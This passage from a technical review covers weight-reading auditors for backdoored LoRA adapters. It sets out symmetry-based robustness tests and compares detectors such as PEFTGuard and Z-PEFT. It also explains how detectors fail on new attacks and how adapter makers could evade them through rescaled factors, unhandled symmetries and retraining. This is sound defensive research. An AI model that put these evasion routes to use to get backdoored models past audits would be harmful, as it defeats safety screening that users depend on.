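Copies of one model should be kept together in either the training data or the test data. They don't add to the sample size, so a test of 100 models with ten copies each has a sample size of 100. If the auditor changes its verdict on none of n models, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or about 3% for 100 models.

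### Why the test needs both numbers

Let r be the share of models on which the verdict changes from right to wrong, u the share on which it changes from wrong to right, and q the share on which one wrong answer replaces another. Then

change in accuracy = u − r,

disagreement rate = r + u + q.

Helpful and harmful changes cancel in the first formula and add up in the second. For example, of the 200 verdicts from the previous section's augmented digit reader, 38 went from right to wrong, 17 went from wrong to right, and 21 went from one wrong digit to another. Accuracy fell by (38 − 17)/200, or 10.5 percentage points, but 76 verdicts (38%) changed.

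A yes-or-no auditor has only one wrong answer for each model, so q is zero, but gains and losses in accuracy can still cancel. Suppose a change makes the auditor miss 60 backdoored adapters it used to catch, and catch 60 others it used to miss. Its accuracy stays the same, but an attacker can now get the first 60 past it.

The disagreement rate is just as misleading without accuracy. When Cha and colleagues asked the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B to name the shape encoded by each of 60 networks, it chose option F every time, whether they gave it the original weights, transformed weights or no weights, so its disagreement rate was zero.

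### Eight readers of small image networks

Cha and colleagues ran the full test on 120 networks that encode simple shapes and 200 that encode digits. Each network has one hidden layer, with 32 ReLU neurons for shapes and 64 for digits. The first five readers in the table are linear. The set readers use the order-ignoring design from the previous section. "Changed" means the researchers reordered the neurons and rescaled them by powers of two from 1/16 to 16.

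| Reader's input | Shapes: original | Shapes: changed | Shapes: disagreement | Digits: original | Digits: changed | Digits: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened weights | 32.5% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 13.5% | 7.0% | 89.5% |
| Weight statistics | 96.7% | 24.2% | 75.0% | 33.0% | 11.5% | 89.0% |
| Statistics of normalised weights | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Flattened canonical form | 71.7% | 71.7% | 0% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
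| Network outputs at 81 points | 100% | 100% | 0% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Set of neurons | 96.7% | 20.0% | 80.8% | 68.5% | 20.0% | 83.5% |
| Set of neurons, with augmentation | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 66.0% | 55.5% | 38.0% |
| Set of normalised neurons | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 0% |

Testing each change separately shows which one causes a problem. On shapes, the plain set reader's accuracy stayed at 96.7% when the researchers only reordered the neurons, but fell to 26.7% when they only rescaled them. A developer who tested only neuron order would have missed the problem. Normalising the scales eliminated it, but lowered accuracy on the original shapes by 1.7 points. Accuracy on the digits did not fall.

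The failures are not explained by badly fitted networks, because the plain set reader still fell from 100% to 20% on the quarter of shape networks that reproduced their shapes best.

These networks are tiny, and each encodes a single image. The figures therefore don't predict how often an adapter auditor would change its verdict.

### When accuracy hardly moves

A larger test used 10,000 networks that encode small colour photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 sine neurons, so the changes that preserve their function are the bias shifts and sign flips listed earlier. Cha and colleagues compared ProbeGen, which reads only a network's outputs on learned inputs, with HiddenProbe, which also reads the responses of hidden neurons. The results are averages over three trained copies of each reader.

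| Change | HiddenProbe: accuracy | HiddenProbe: disagreement | ProbeGen: accuracy | ProbeGen: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 57.3% | – |
| Biases shifted by one period | 57.6% | 7.3% | 57.3% | 0% |
| Biases shifted by three periods | 54.4% | 22.0% | 57.3% | 0% |
| Signs flipped | 57.9% | 10.5% | 57.3% | 0% |

A one-period shift lowered HiddenProbe's accuracy by about 0.2 points, which could easily be noise, but it changed the answer for about 730 of the 10,000 photographs. Sign flips changed more answers, and accuracy rose slightly.

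In the smaller experiment from the previous section, which used wider networks and only 1,000 training photographs, the same shift changed 61.6% of HiddenProbe's answers and reduced its accuracy from 30.0% to 21.9%. The size of the problem evidently depends on the set-up, so a result for one auditor doesn't transfer to another, even if the two share an architecture.

The researchers used that smaller experiment to find out which information caused the changes. They altered HiddenProbe's input one symmetry at a time and kept the rest of the reader the same. One version wraps every value that enters a sine function back into a single period. Another removes the sign by multiplying h, the list of a neuron's responses to all the probes, by its own first entry h₁. A sign flip turns h into −h, but the product stays the same because (−h₁)(−h) = h₁h.

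| Reader | Accuracy on original files | Disagreement after one-period shift | Disagreement after sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenProbe | 30.0% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| HiddenProbe trained on shifted copies | 29.4% | 18.0% | 13.2% |
| HiddenProbe with wrapped values | 29.3% | 0% | 19.1% |
| HiddenProbe with sign-free products | 28.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Graph network over neurons | 25.2% | 81.6% | 74.2% |
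| ProbeGen | 29.2% | 0% | 0% |

Reordering the neurons changed none of these readers' answers. But the graph network, which is designed to ignore neuron order, was among the most sensitive to the other two symmetries. A label such as "permutation-invariant" is therefore weak evidence about an auditor until someone has tested every other symmetry on the list. Wrapping the values and removing the signs each seemed to lower accuracy by about a point or less, and may have had no effect.

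### An invariant auditor can still be a poor one

Several of the invariant readers in the table of eight recognise digits badly. Cha and colleagues ran an experiment that rules out, for the digit networks, the explanation that normalising or sorting the weights destroys information.

They recorded the response hⱼ(x) of every hidden neuron at 169 points x and put the neurons in canonical form. Together with the outgoing weights vⱼ and the output bias c, this makes 10,881 numbers per network, which determine the network's output at all 169 points. A small neural network trained on these numbers recognised 38.7% of the digits. The researchers then computed

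v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + v₆₄h₆₄(x) + c

for every point and gave the same kind of reader only the 169 results. It recognised 81.5%, about as many as a reader trained directly on the networks' outputs (81.3%).

The first reader received all the information but didn't learn the multiplication and addition needed to use it, which isn't very surprising with only 600 training networks. It also had 2.9 million trainable parameters, compared with 112,000 for the second, so part of the gap may come from overfitting.

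An auditor that reads LoRA factors has a similar task, because it must learn to multiply them. A developer who finds a disagreement rate of zero should therefore also compare the auditor with one that reads the models' outputs. If the output-reading auditor does much better, the original auditor is leaving evidence unused.

### Checking that the function hasn't changed

A weight change that preserves a network's outputs in exact algebra can still alter them when a computer carries it out, and an auditor that detected this real difference would then wrongly fail the test. For the CIFAR10 networks, Cha and colleagues made every change in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the outputs before and after on the full image grid, at 128 other points and at every input the readers had learned to use. The largest difference was about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

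In BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the same bias shifts changed some outputs by up to 0.13 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. BF16 stores numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/128, so a bias in that range can be off by up to 1/256. These sine neurons multiply their input by 30, which turns that into an error of up to about 0.12 radians.

Switching HiddenProbe from BF16 to 32-bit arithmetic also changed 2.2% to 2.4% of its answers on unmodified networks, about a third as many as the one-period shift did. Both versions of a model therefore have to go through exactly the same software at the same precision.

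Running two networks on sample inputs leaves open what happens on other inputs. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and inputs between −1 and 1, Cha and colleagues derive a limit that covers all of them. Let neuron j have incoming weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and outgoing weight vⱼ, let c be the output bias, and mark the rounded values with a prime. The outputs can differ by at most

|c − c′| + Σⱼ (|vⱼ − vⱼ′|Mⱼ + |vⱼ′|δⱼ),

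where Mⱼ is the largest value the neuron can reach and δⱼ is the sum of the absolute rounding errors in its incoming weights and bias. Take the neuron 2·ReLU(3x + 1), for which M = 4, and suppose that rounding turns the 3 into 3.001 and the 2 into 2.001. The limit is 0.001 × 4 + 2.001 × 0.001 = 0.006001, and the outputs differ by exactly that amount at x = 1.

No comparably tight limit is available for a language model, so the tester must rely on samples. *Same Function, Different Gradients* offers a practical standard: it records the largest change in any raw output score and the share of predictions that change, and discards any run that fails this check before examining anything else. No prediction changed in its tests on text and image classifiers. In one test on GPT-2-large, rounding changed 0.05% of the predicted next tokens. The tests used full 32-bit multiplication because graphics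 cards can otherwise round numbers for speed.

### Language models as auditors

Language models that read weights need a different version of the test, because many of them give varying answers to the same file.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about the weights of toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters. Its training set contained harmless anomalies, such as dead neurons, but no backdoors. When tested on distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the simplest kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. At a threshold that caught 94% of the models with the simplest kind, it also flagged 20% of the clean models. *LoRAcles* applies a similar idea to full-sized language models, training models to read a LoRA adapter's weights and answer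 questions about what the adapter learned.

We can't tell from these scores whether the answers depend on arbitrary coordinates. Kabra and colleagues' questions were about features such as amplified matrices and concentrated singular values. Multiplying a head's value matrix by 4 and dividing its output matrix by 4 changes how amplified each one looks but doesn't change the model's behaviour. If a reader of this kind computes its score without random sampling, scoring each version of a model once is enough to test the reader.

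General-purpose chatbots usually sample their answers, so their scores can vary between runs. In an exploratory test, Cha and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Terra the printed weights of 60 shape networks. It named 42 shapes correctly from the original weights and 29 from the transformed ones. When they asked again about the original weights, it named 36 correctly. The drop was no longer statistically significant when measured from this second score.

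Correcting for the auditor's randomness by subtracting the disagreement rate between two answers to the original file can miss even an extreme difference in how it responds to the two versions. Suppose an auditor picks evenly at random among six answers, A to F, when it sees the original file and always answers A when it sees the transformed one. Two answers to the original differ 5/6 of the time. An answer to the original and an answer to the transformed file also differ 5/6 of the time, so the subtraction gives zero.

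Asking repeatedly about both versions solves this. Let p and q be the probabilities of each answer for the two versions. The quantity

½(chance that two answers to the original match + chance that two answers to the transformed file match) − (chance that answers to different versions match)

equals half the squared distance between p and q, so it is zero only when they are identical. In the example it is ½(1/6 + 1) − 1/6 = 5/12. To test whether an estimate above zero could be luck, the researchers reassign each network's answers to the two versions in every possible way, 20 ways for three answers per version, and check how often this gives a value as large as the real one.

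They then put three fresh questions per version to two stronger models, which made 720 answers in all.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, transformed | Two answers to the original differ | Answers to different versions differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.3% | 81.1% | 13.3% | 15.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.7% | 79.4% | 16.7% | 20.9% |

Both models lost about 7 points of accuracy, and the uncertainty intervals exclude zero. But the test of whether the answers followed the same distribution was inconclusive for both (p = 0.16). The test had little data because a network contributes nothing to it when at least five of its six answers agree, which left 9 informative networks for Astra and 13 for Sol. The transformation probably does reduce these models' accuracy somewhat. Settling such a question for an auditor will require many more files or access to the auditor's answer probabilities.

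A complementary test destroys the function the network computes and checks whether the auditor's answer changes. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of an image classifier trained on CIFAR10 photographs. Claude named the dataset correctly with 90% confidence. Ahmed then shuffled the numbers within each weight array, which cut the classifier's accuracy from 82% to 8%, below chance. Claude's best guess was still CIFAR10, but its confidence fell to 45%. Apparently, it could guess the dataset from the number and shapes of the arrays, without using the arrangement of the weights. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact confidence figures mean little.

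Ahmed's other control reordered the classifier's outputs. Output 2 now stands for a different class, so the change isn't a symmetry, and the correct description changes too. Claude correctly grouped the four vehicle outputs but gave them the class names that usually belong in those positions, and all four names were wrong.

### Measurements based on gradients

Some methods for examining a model rely on gradients, for example to rank attention heads by how much they matter. *Same Function, Different Gradients* applies the same test to them. Multiplying a head's query matrix by c and dividing its key matrix by c rescales their gradients the opposite way, as with the paired matrices discussed earlier. A common importance score is the combined length of the two gradients,

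√(k²c² + g²/c²),

where g and k are the lengths of the query and key gradients before the change.

Suppose both gradients have length 1 in one head and length 3 in another. The scores are √2 ≈ 1.41 and √18 ≈ 4.24, so the second head looks more important. Rescaling the first head with c = 5 raises its score to √25.04 ≈ 5.00 and reverses the order. The paper proves that the right choice of scales can produce any ranking of the heads, because the score has no upper limit and each head has its own c.

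In 66 tests on attention layers of text classifiers, typically only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. The researchers also removed the 22 lowest-scoring heads, out of 144, from each of two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier. The two lists of removed heads differed in only four heads, but one pruned model was right 94.8% of the time and the other 50.9%, close to guessing. Balancing the paired matrices before computing the scores made the lists identical in all 14 tests of this kind, though it doesn't guarantee a good list.

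For LoRA adapters the difficulty goes deeper, because the symmetry can mix the r components and not just rescale them. Take B = diag(1, 2) and A = diag(3, 1) again, with G = [1 t; 0 1]. The first component, meaning the first column of B times the first row of A, changes from

[3 0; 0 0] to [3 −t; 0 0].

The second component changes to compensate, so ΔW stays the same. With t = 100, deleting the first component would change the update by about 100 instead of 3. A finding such as "component 7 carries the backdoor" is therefore meaningless for components of the stored factors, but it can be meaningful for components of a singular value decomposition if the singular values are well separated.

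Gradients with respect to the model's input avoid this problem because they depend only on the function the model computes. In the paper's check on an image classifier, they stayed the same to within 1%.

### A checklist for an adapter auditor

The same procedure works for LoRA adapters, with the changes in the table. Han and colleagues tested W2T with random G matrices, which covers the second row.

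| Change | Settings to try | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply B by c and divide A by c | Powers of two from 1/1,024 to 1,024 | Yes, unless numbers overflow or underflow |
| Replace (B, A) with (BG, G⁻¹A) | Condition numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 | Up to rounding |
| Reorder components and flip their signs | Random choices | Yes |
| Pad the rank | 16 to 32 and 64, with zeros in B, random rows in A and α adjusted | Yes |
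| Change the number format | 32-bit, FP16, BF16 | No |
| Change value and output updates together | One or more extra units of rank | Up to rounding |

The condition number κ is the largest singular value of G divided by the smallest. The tester can make a G with a chosen κ by multiplying a random rotation, a diagonal matrix with entries from 1/√κ to √κ, and another random rotation. Overall scale needs its own row, because multiplying G by 1,000 does not change κ.

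A large κ magnifies rounding error. If ε is the relative rounding error of the number format, storing BG and G⁻¹A can change their product by up to about 2εκ‖B‖‖A‖. For κ = 100, this bound is about 0.00001‖B‖‖A‖ in 32-bit numbers and 0.8‖B‖‖A‖ in BF16, where ε is about 0.004. The transformed files should therefore use at least 32 bits, even if the originals are in BF16. The format row is a separate test of realistic small changes, and the tester should report both the verdicts and how much the model's outputs changed.

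The last row is the one most likely to catch an auditor that reads ΔW, since the others leave ΔW unchanged or nearly so. For a matrix S that differs from the identity by a matrix of rank 1, the new updates are

ΔV′ = S(W_V + ΔV) − W_V and ΔO′ = (W_O + ΔO)S⁻¹ − W_O.

Each update needs at most one more unit of rank. As with the cancelling updates described earlier, the adapter has to cover both matrices.

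*Same Function, Different Gradients* recommends reporting results separately for mild (scale factors of 0.5 to 2), medium (0.25 to 4) and aggressive (0.125 to 10) settings. In the eight public models it examined, balancing the paired matrices required factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. An auditor that fails at mild settings is unreliable even for files from honest publishers. One that fails only at aggressive settings may still be useful for studying ordinary files, but not for screening files from strangers, who can choose any setting.

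For the same reason, an average over random copies isn't enough. The tester should make, say, 20 copies of each adapter and also report the share of adapters for which at least one copy changed the verdict. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of changing it, that share would be about 64%. The tester should count backdoored adapters whose verdict changes to "clean" separately from clean adapters whose verdict changes to "backdoored".

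Finally, in the numerical check, the tester should run both versions of each backdoored adapter with and without its trigger, because outputs on ordinary prompts could match perfectly even if rounding had weakened the backdoor.

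## How well current adapter detectors work, and which symmetries they respect

Most published detectors for LoRA adapters use the product ΔW = BA, or numbers computed from it, so their outputs don't depend on how a file splits the update into B and A. Several of them make almost no mistakes on adapters that resemble their training examples, but they often fail on new attacks, fine-tuning methods or base models. The choice of B and A can't explain those failures.

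### Reading the whole update

PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues' detector, multiplies an adapter's factors to get the update ΔW for the query and value matrices of every layer. For Llama-2-7B, that makes 64 matrices with 1.07 billion entries in total. A convolutional network shrinks these matrices, and fully connected layers then classify the adapter. Because the input is ΔW, it is the same for all factors with the same product, and padding an adapter to a higher rank doesn't change it. The input also keeps the sign and directions of the update, so updates that differ in either give different inputs.

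The researchers trained and tested it on PADBench, their collection of 13,300 adapters. Most configurations have 250 clean adapters and 250 whose training data included 5% poisoned examples. On news articles and film reviews, the triggers are of four kinds:

- **RIPPLES:** a rare word such as "cf"
- **InsertSent:** a fixed sentence
- **Syntactic:** a particular sentence structure
- **StyleBkd:** a biblical style of writing.

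Most of the language-model adapters change only queries and values. They therefore can't contain the cancelling pairs of updates described earlier.

When the training and test adapters came from the same configuration, PEFTGuard was 98% to 100% accurate for every attack, base model and fine-tuning method. It reached 97% accuracy after training on only 100 adapters. An older method, which examines a model's internal responses to specially optimised inputs, was 88% accurate on a film-review task and 51% accurate on an instruction-following task.

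### Reading singular values and norms

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. Their detector looks only at the 21st layer and computes five quantities for each of the four attention updates:

- the largest singular value
- the norm of ΔW
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

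The detector uses logistic regression to turn a weighted sum of 20 numbers computed from ΔW into a probability. These numbers don't depend on the choice of factors or padding, but they also stay the same when ΔW changes sign, so the detector can't distinguish ΔW from −ΔW, even though the two generally affect the model differently.

The detection method made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored test adapters for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each model needed its own trained detector, and the attacks used only two triggers. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a scan of the 8,530 repositories that Kliukovkin counted would produce about 500 false alarms.

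Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Z-PEFT* that summaries of a whole matrix can hide a change confined to one attention head. Their detector, also called Z-PEFT, splits the query update, the value update and their sum by head, then computes 16 numbers for each part: the eight largest singular values and eight summaries of the spectrum. An adapter for Llama-2-7B yields 49,152 numbers, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard reads. Like the 20-number detector, Z-PEFT can't distinguish an adapter from a copy with every update negated. Its AUROC was 0.9986 on PADBench configurations represented in its training set.

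*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports detecting backdoored adapters with a single number, the "norm spread", which measures how much the norm of BA, corrected for matrix size, varies across an adapter's 196 matrices. It perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B from 4 clean ones, but the lowest backdoored value was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

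These studies disagree about which features best reveal a backdoor. In the 20-number study, norms were the weakest of the five features, with an average AUROC of about 0.6 when used alone, and measures of concentration did much better. In the norm study, most measures of concentration performed close to chance. The difference may come from the clean adapters. In the norm study, clean and backdoored adapters learned the same task from the same data, apart from the poisoned examples. In the 20-number study, the clean adapters covered eight datasets, and the ordinary differences in norm among them could easily hide a small increase caused by a backdoor.

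### Reading directions

Two other detectors keep some of the directions that singular values leave out. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) looks for harmful changes in general behaviour instead of backdoors. Ten healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers. The other fourteen adapters came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Paul swapped the answers in each pair so that the model learned to prefer harmful answers in eight of these adapters and unhelpful answers in six.

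The classifier uses norms, measures of concentration, and the angles between each update's leading output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. On a test set of only 11 adapters, it perfectly separated the healthy ones from the altered ones, which in this test also included some made by a method other than DPO. Paul also flattened the complete updates into lists of 352 million numbers, but used these only to look for the main patterns of variation. That length matches the products ΔW, so this analysis doesn't depend on the factors either.

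In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) try to identify image adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material. They do this without generating any images, because testing a model's behaviour may be illegal in this case. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, trained its detectors only on benign adapters. The closest substitute for the real target was the apparent age of people in synthetic face pictures.

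Their detector reads the leading output direction of ΔW in the layers that connect the text prompt to the image. This direction doesn't depend on how ΔW is factored, the rank or the overall scale. The detector also aligns signs, so it can't distinguish ΔW from −ΔW. In cross-validation, it distinguished adapters trained on children, youths and adults with an average AUROC of 0.993. On 957 adapters covering seven kinds of subject, the figure was 0.976. The age detector made no confident classifications among 627 adapters unrelated to people. These results support the approach, but the tests used only benign substitutes, so the detector's accuracy on the actual target is unknown.

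### Redundancies that remain

None of these six papers reports a test with random G matrices like the one Han and colleagues ran for W2T. Apart from rounding, G doesn't change features computed from BA, so the omission matters less for them than for a detector that reads raw factors. But using BA doesn't remove every redundancy in an adapter file.

The clearest gap is that none of the papers includes the scale s = α/r in its formula for the update. As described earlier, doubling α and halving B leaves the model's function unchanged, but it halves the norm spread and every entry that PEFTGuard reads. It also changes 11 of Z-PEFT's 16 numbers per head. The image detector isn't affected, because it reads only a direction.

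The missing scale may also partly explain why the norm study's threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. If α stayed at 16, then s fell from 2 at rank 8 to ½ at rank 32, so BA would have to be four times as large to produce the same effective update.

Z-PEFT has a smaller problem with padding. One of its features is the kurtosis of the singular values, which depends on how many values there are. For the singular values 3 and 2, the formula gives −2. Padding the adapter by two ranks changes the list to 3, 2, 0, 0 and the result to about −1.72, unless the software removes the zeros first. The researchers found that kurtosis was among the features that contributed most to Z-PEFT's classifications.

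Three other gaps affect particular methods or features:

- For DoRA adapters, PEFTGuard reads BA but not the learned column lengths, so it is exposed to the column rescaling described earlier.
- Paul's angles depend on the signs of singular vectors, which are arbitrary, and the paper gives no sign convention.
- The norm study's ratio of B to A had an AUROC of 0.867 on the 34 Qwen adapters and 1.000 on six adapters for Llama-3.2-1B, but anyone can change it by rescaling the factors.

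A developer can easily fix all of these problems by including s, dropping zero singular values, reading DoRA's final matrix and leaving out the ratio.

### New attacks

The failures on new kinds of adapter are harder to fix. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one of the four attacks and tested it on another, its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.99. Accuracy was often exactly 50%, even where the AUROC was above 0.8. The detector still usually scored backdoored adapters higher than clean ones, but the scores had shifted so far that nearly all fell on the same side of the threshold.

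Detectors do better when trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth. The table shows AUROC on news-classification adapters. Sun and colleagues made the "improved" version of PEFTGuard by averaging three trained classifiers and using contrastive learning, which encourages a classifier to represent adapters with the same label similarly.

| Unseen attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, improved | Spectral detector |
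|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Pitzalis and colleagues compared Z-PEFT only with the version limited to 24 hours of training, which completed almost three passes through the data. The improved version did slightly better than Z-PEFT on average, although the two teams may have divided the adapters differently. Z-PEFT's clearest advantage is therefore that it takes little time and memory to train. It trained in 31 minutes from a 164 MiB file of features, whereas the full updates would have needed about 3.3 TiB of memory.

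The spectral detector's mean of 0.468 is worse than guessing. The version tested uses five numbers from one layer, as Pitzalis and colleagues describe. The 20-number version needs all four attention updates, and PADBench supplies only query and value weights. Poor transfer between attacks wasn't the main problem, because even when trained and tested on the same attack, the five-number detector scored only 0.452 for RIPPLES, 0.413 for Syntactic and 0.640 for StyleBkd. The five numbers apparently didn't contain enough evidence about these adapters.

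A detector can also miss a backdoor because it checks the wrong matrices. Bulut's language model flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from a summary of their weights, but in another set it flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and no clean ones. One table in the summary describes the feed-forward layers, and it was empty for the LoRA adapters because they had changed only attention.

### New fine-tuning methods and base models

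Two detectors trained on other kinds of adapters did worse than chance on AdaLoRA. A PEFTGuard classifier trained on LoRA adapters transferred almost perfectly to QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, but its AUROC on AdaLoRA was 0.000, meaning it scored every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Z-PEFT's AUROC was 0.263 when AdaLoRA was the held-out method and at least 0.992 for any other. The AdaLoRA adapters had rank 8, but low rank doesn't explain the failure, because PEFTGuard perfectly separated clean from backdoored LoRA+ adapters of the same rank.

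An AUROC near zero means that the detector separates clean adapters from backdoored ones but ranks them in reverse. As an invented example, suppose that a detector flags adapters whose updates concentrate in few directions, and that the effective number of directions is 6 for clean LoRA adapters and 4 for backdoored ones. If the numbers for AdaLoRA are 2 for clean adapters and 3 for backdoored ones, the detector ranks every clean AdaLoRA adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. AdaLoRA could cause such a shift because it switches off components during training, which changes the singular values directly. Reversing the scores would fix the ranking, but only someone with labelled AdaLoRA adapters would know to do so. Both detectors reached an AUROC of 1.000 when their training sets included such adapters.

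A version of Paul's classifier trained only on healthy and DPO adapters also had an AUROC of 0.00 on "steering" adapters. Rather than training these in the ordinary way, Paul computed directions in the model's activity associated with unwanted behaviour and wrote them directly into the factors. The classifier gave all of the steering adapters lower scores than the DPO adapters. This result is less informative than it looks, because the steering adapters produced incoherent text at every strength and Paul's description doesn't say how they ranked against healthy adapters.

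When the base model changed to Qwen2.5-7B, the norm spread's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.645 on 23 adapters, and none of the 19 weight features in the study exceeded 0.70. The random seed affected the norms more than the poisoned examples did. Poisoning shifted the norm spread by about four times its standard deviation among clean adapters at 1.5 billion parameters, but by only a quarter of that standard deviation at 7 billion. A new threshold wouldn't help, because the poisoned and clean adapters overlap. With its original threshold, a behavioural detector in the same study correctly classified all seven of the 7-billion-parameter adapters it was tested on.

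On Llama-3.2-1B, the norm spread scored 0.56, but four other features perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. This is weak evidence, because a feature unrelated to backdoors has a 1 in 10 chance of separating two groups of three in either direction, so about two of 19 such features should do so by luck.

### The detectors compared

The scores are AUROC unless marked as accuracy.

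| Detector | Input | What it ignores | Test set | In-domain score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | All of ΔW for queries and values | Factors, padding | PADBench | 98–100% accuracy | 0.66–0.99 from one attack to another; 0.000 on AdaLoRA |
| Spectral detector | 20 numbers from one layer | Factors, padding; also sign and most directions | 100 adapters for each of three models | 100% accuracy | 0.468 on unseen attacks (five-number version) |
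| Z-PEFT | 16 numbers per head for queries, values and their sum | Factors; also overall sign and most directions | PADBench | 0.9986 | 0.943 on unseen attacks; 0.263 on AdaLoRA |
| Norm spread | Norms of BA in 196 matrices | Factors, padding; also sign and all directions | 34 adapters, 4 of them clean | 1.000 | 0.645 on a larger model |
| Paul's classifier | Norms, concentration and output directions | Factors, apart from arbitrary signs; also input directions | 11 adapters | 1.00 | 0.00 on steering adapters (version trained without them) |
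| Image detector | Leading output directions | Factors, padding, scale; also sign and input directions | 957 adapters, seven subjects | 0.976 | 0.77 and 0.85 on birds from a new dataset |

### Backdoor or training recipe?

In these benchmarks, an adapter counts as "backdoored" if its training data included poisoned examples, whether or not the backdoor works. PADBench's backdoored AdaLoRA adapters gave the attacker's output on only 11.2% of triggered inputs on average, compared with 92.6% for the corresponding rank-256 LoRA adapters. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept adapters with weak backdoors because even an occasional toxic answer is a risk. PEFTGuard still classified the AdaLoRA adapters perfectly after training on others like them, so it must have relied on something other than a reliable backdoor.

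In the norm study, the backdoor in the 1.5-billion-parameter model never worked with 5 poisoned examples, but the norm spread was 1.101 × 10⁻⁴, above the clean maximum of 1.052 × 10⁻⁴. It was also above the average of 1.085 × 10⁻⁴ for adapters with 20 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked about 73% of the time. Flagging the adapter with 5 examples is a false alarm if the label is whether the model has a backdoor, but correct if the label is whether someone tampered with the data. As explained earlier, labels about a model's function and labels about its history call for different auditors.

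Paul's results suggest that a classifier can also confuse a training method with harm. All the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, while the altered ones came from DPO or steering, so a classifier could get a perfect score by recognising the training method alone. It gave nearly all the DPO adapters a probability of about 0.999 of being altered. Yet the DPO adapters trained to prefer unhelpful answers complied with 15.3% of harmful requests, not much more than the healthy adapters (11.2%) and far less than those trained to prefer harmful answers (26.6%).

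Other evidence suggests that weights do reveal what a model learned. In another of Paul's tests, on only five adapters, a classifier perfectly separated the harmful-answer adapters from the unhelpful-answer ones, although both kinds came from DPO with the same settings. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest output direction of one Llama update and listed the tokens it favoured most. With 5% poisoning, forms of "HACK", the attacker's chosen output, ranked near fifth on average. With 1% poisoning they were almost always missing from the top 20, and in clean adapters they never appeared. The 20-number detector doesn't use this direction.

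Africa and colleagues tested whether their detector was relying on training settings. They varied the rank, learning rate and optimizer at random across their image adapters, then tried to predict these settings from the leading directions. The AUROCs were 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43, so the detector almost certainly wasn't relying on the settings. The source of the pictures did affect the results. A bird detector scored 0.957 when its training set included birds from both of two datasets, but 0.77 and 0.85 when it had to recognise birds from the dataset it hadn't trained on, which suggests it had learned features of the particular datasets as well as of birds in general.

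Paul suggests training a separate detector for each fine-tuning method, plus a general check for unfamiliar methods. But it is hard to know which detector to use. Only 21% of the 63,288 image adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed came with a detailed training record, and a publisher can falsify it.

A better remedy is to train clean and backdoored adapters with the same mixture of methods, ranks, seeds and source data, so that a detector can't use the training recipe as a clue. The developer can then hold out one whole method or attack at a time for testing. The developer also needs to test each backdoored adapter with its trigger, so that failed backdoors don't count as working ones.

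The clean set should include adapters with harmless triggers. Among the image adapters with detailed records, 12.4% used a rare trigger word, often just to produce a particular person or style. A detector trained without such adapters in its clean set could learn to flag any unusual trigger, harmful or not.

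## Whether symmetry-aware auditors resist evasion

The detectors in the previous section were tested on adapters whose makers weren't trying to pass an audit. Someone who is trying can change a file in four broad ways:

1. Make an exact function-preserving change inside a symmetry that the auditor ignores, such as choosing other factors for the same ΔW.
2. Make an exact change outside that symmetry, such as linked updates in an attention head when the auditor handles only the choice of factors.
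3. Make a change that almost preserves the function, such as adding noise or training for a few more steps.
4. Retrain the adapter so that it keeps its harmful behaviour but has ordinary-looking weights.

Invariance rules out only the first of these.

### Exact changes that the auditor ignores

Suppose an auditor computes V(w) = C(y(w)), where y is an invariant step, such as a canonical form or the product ΔW, and C is any classifier. For every member g of the symmetry,

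V(gw) = C(y(gw)) = C(y(w)) = V(w).

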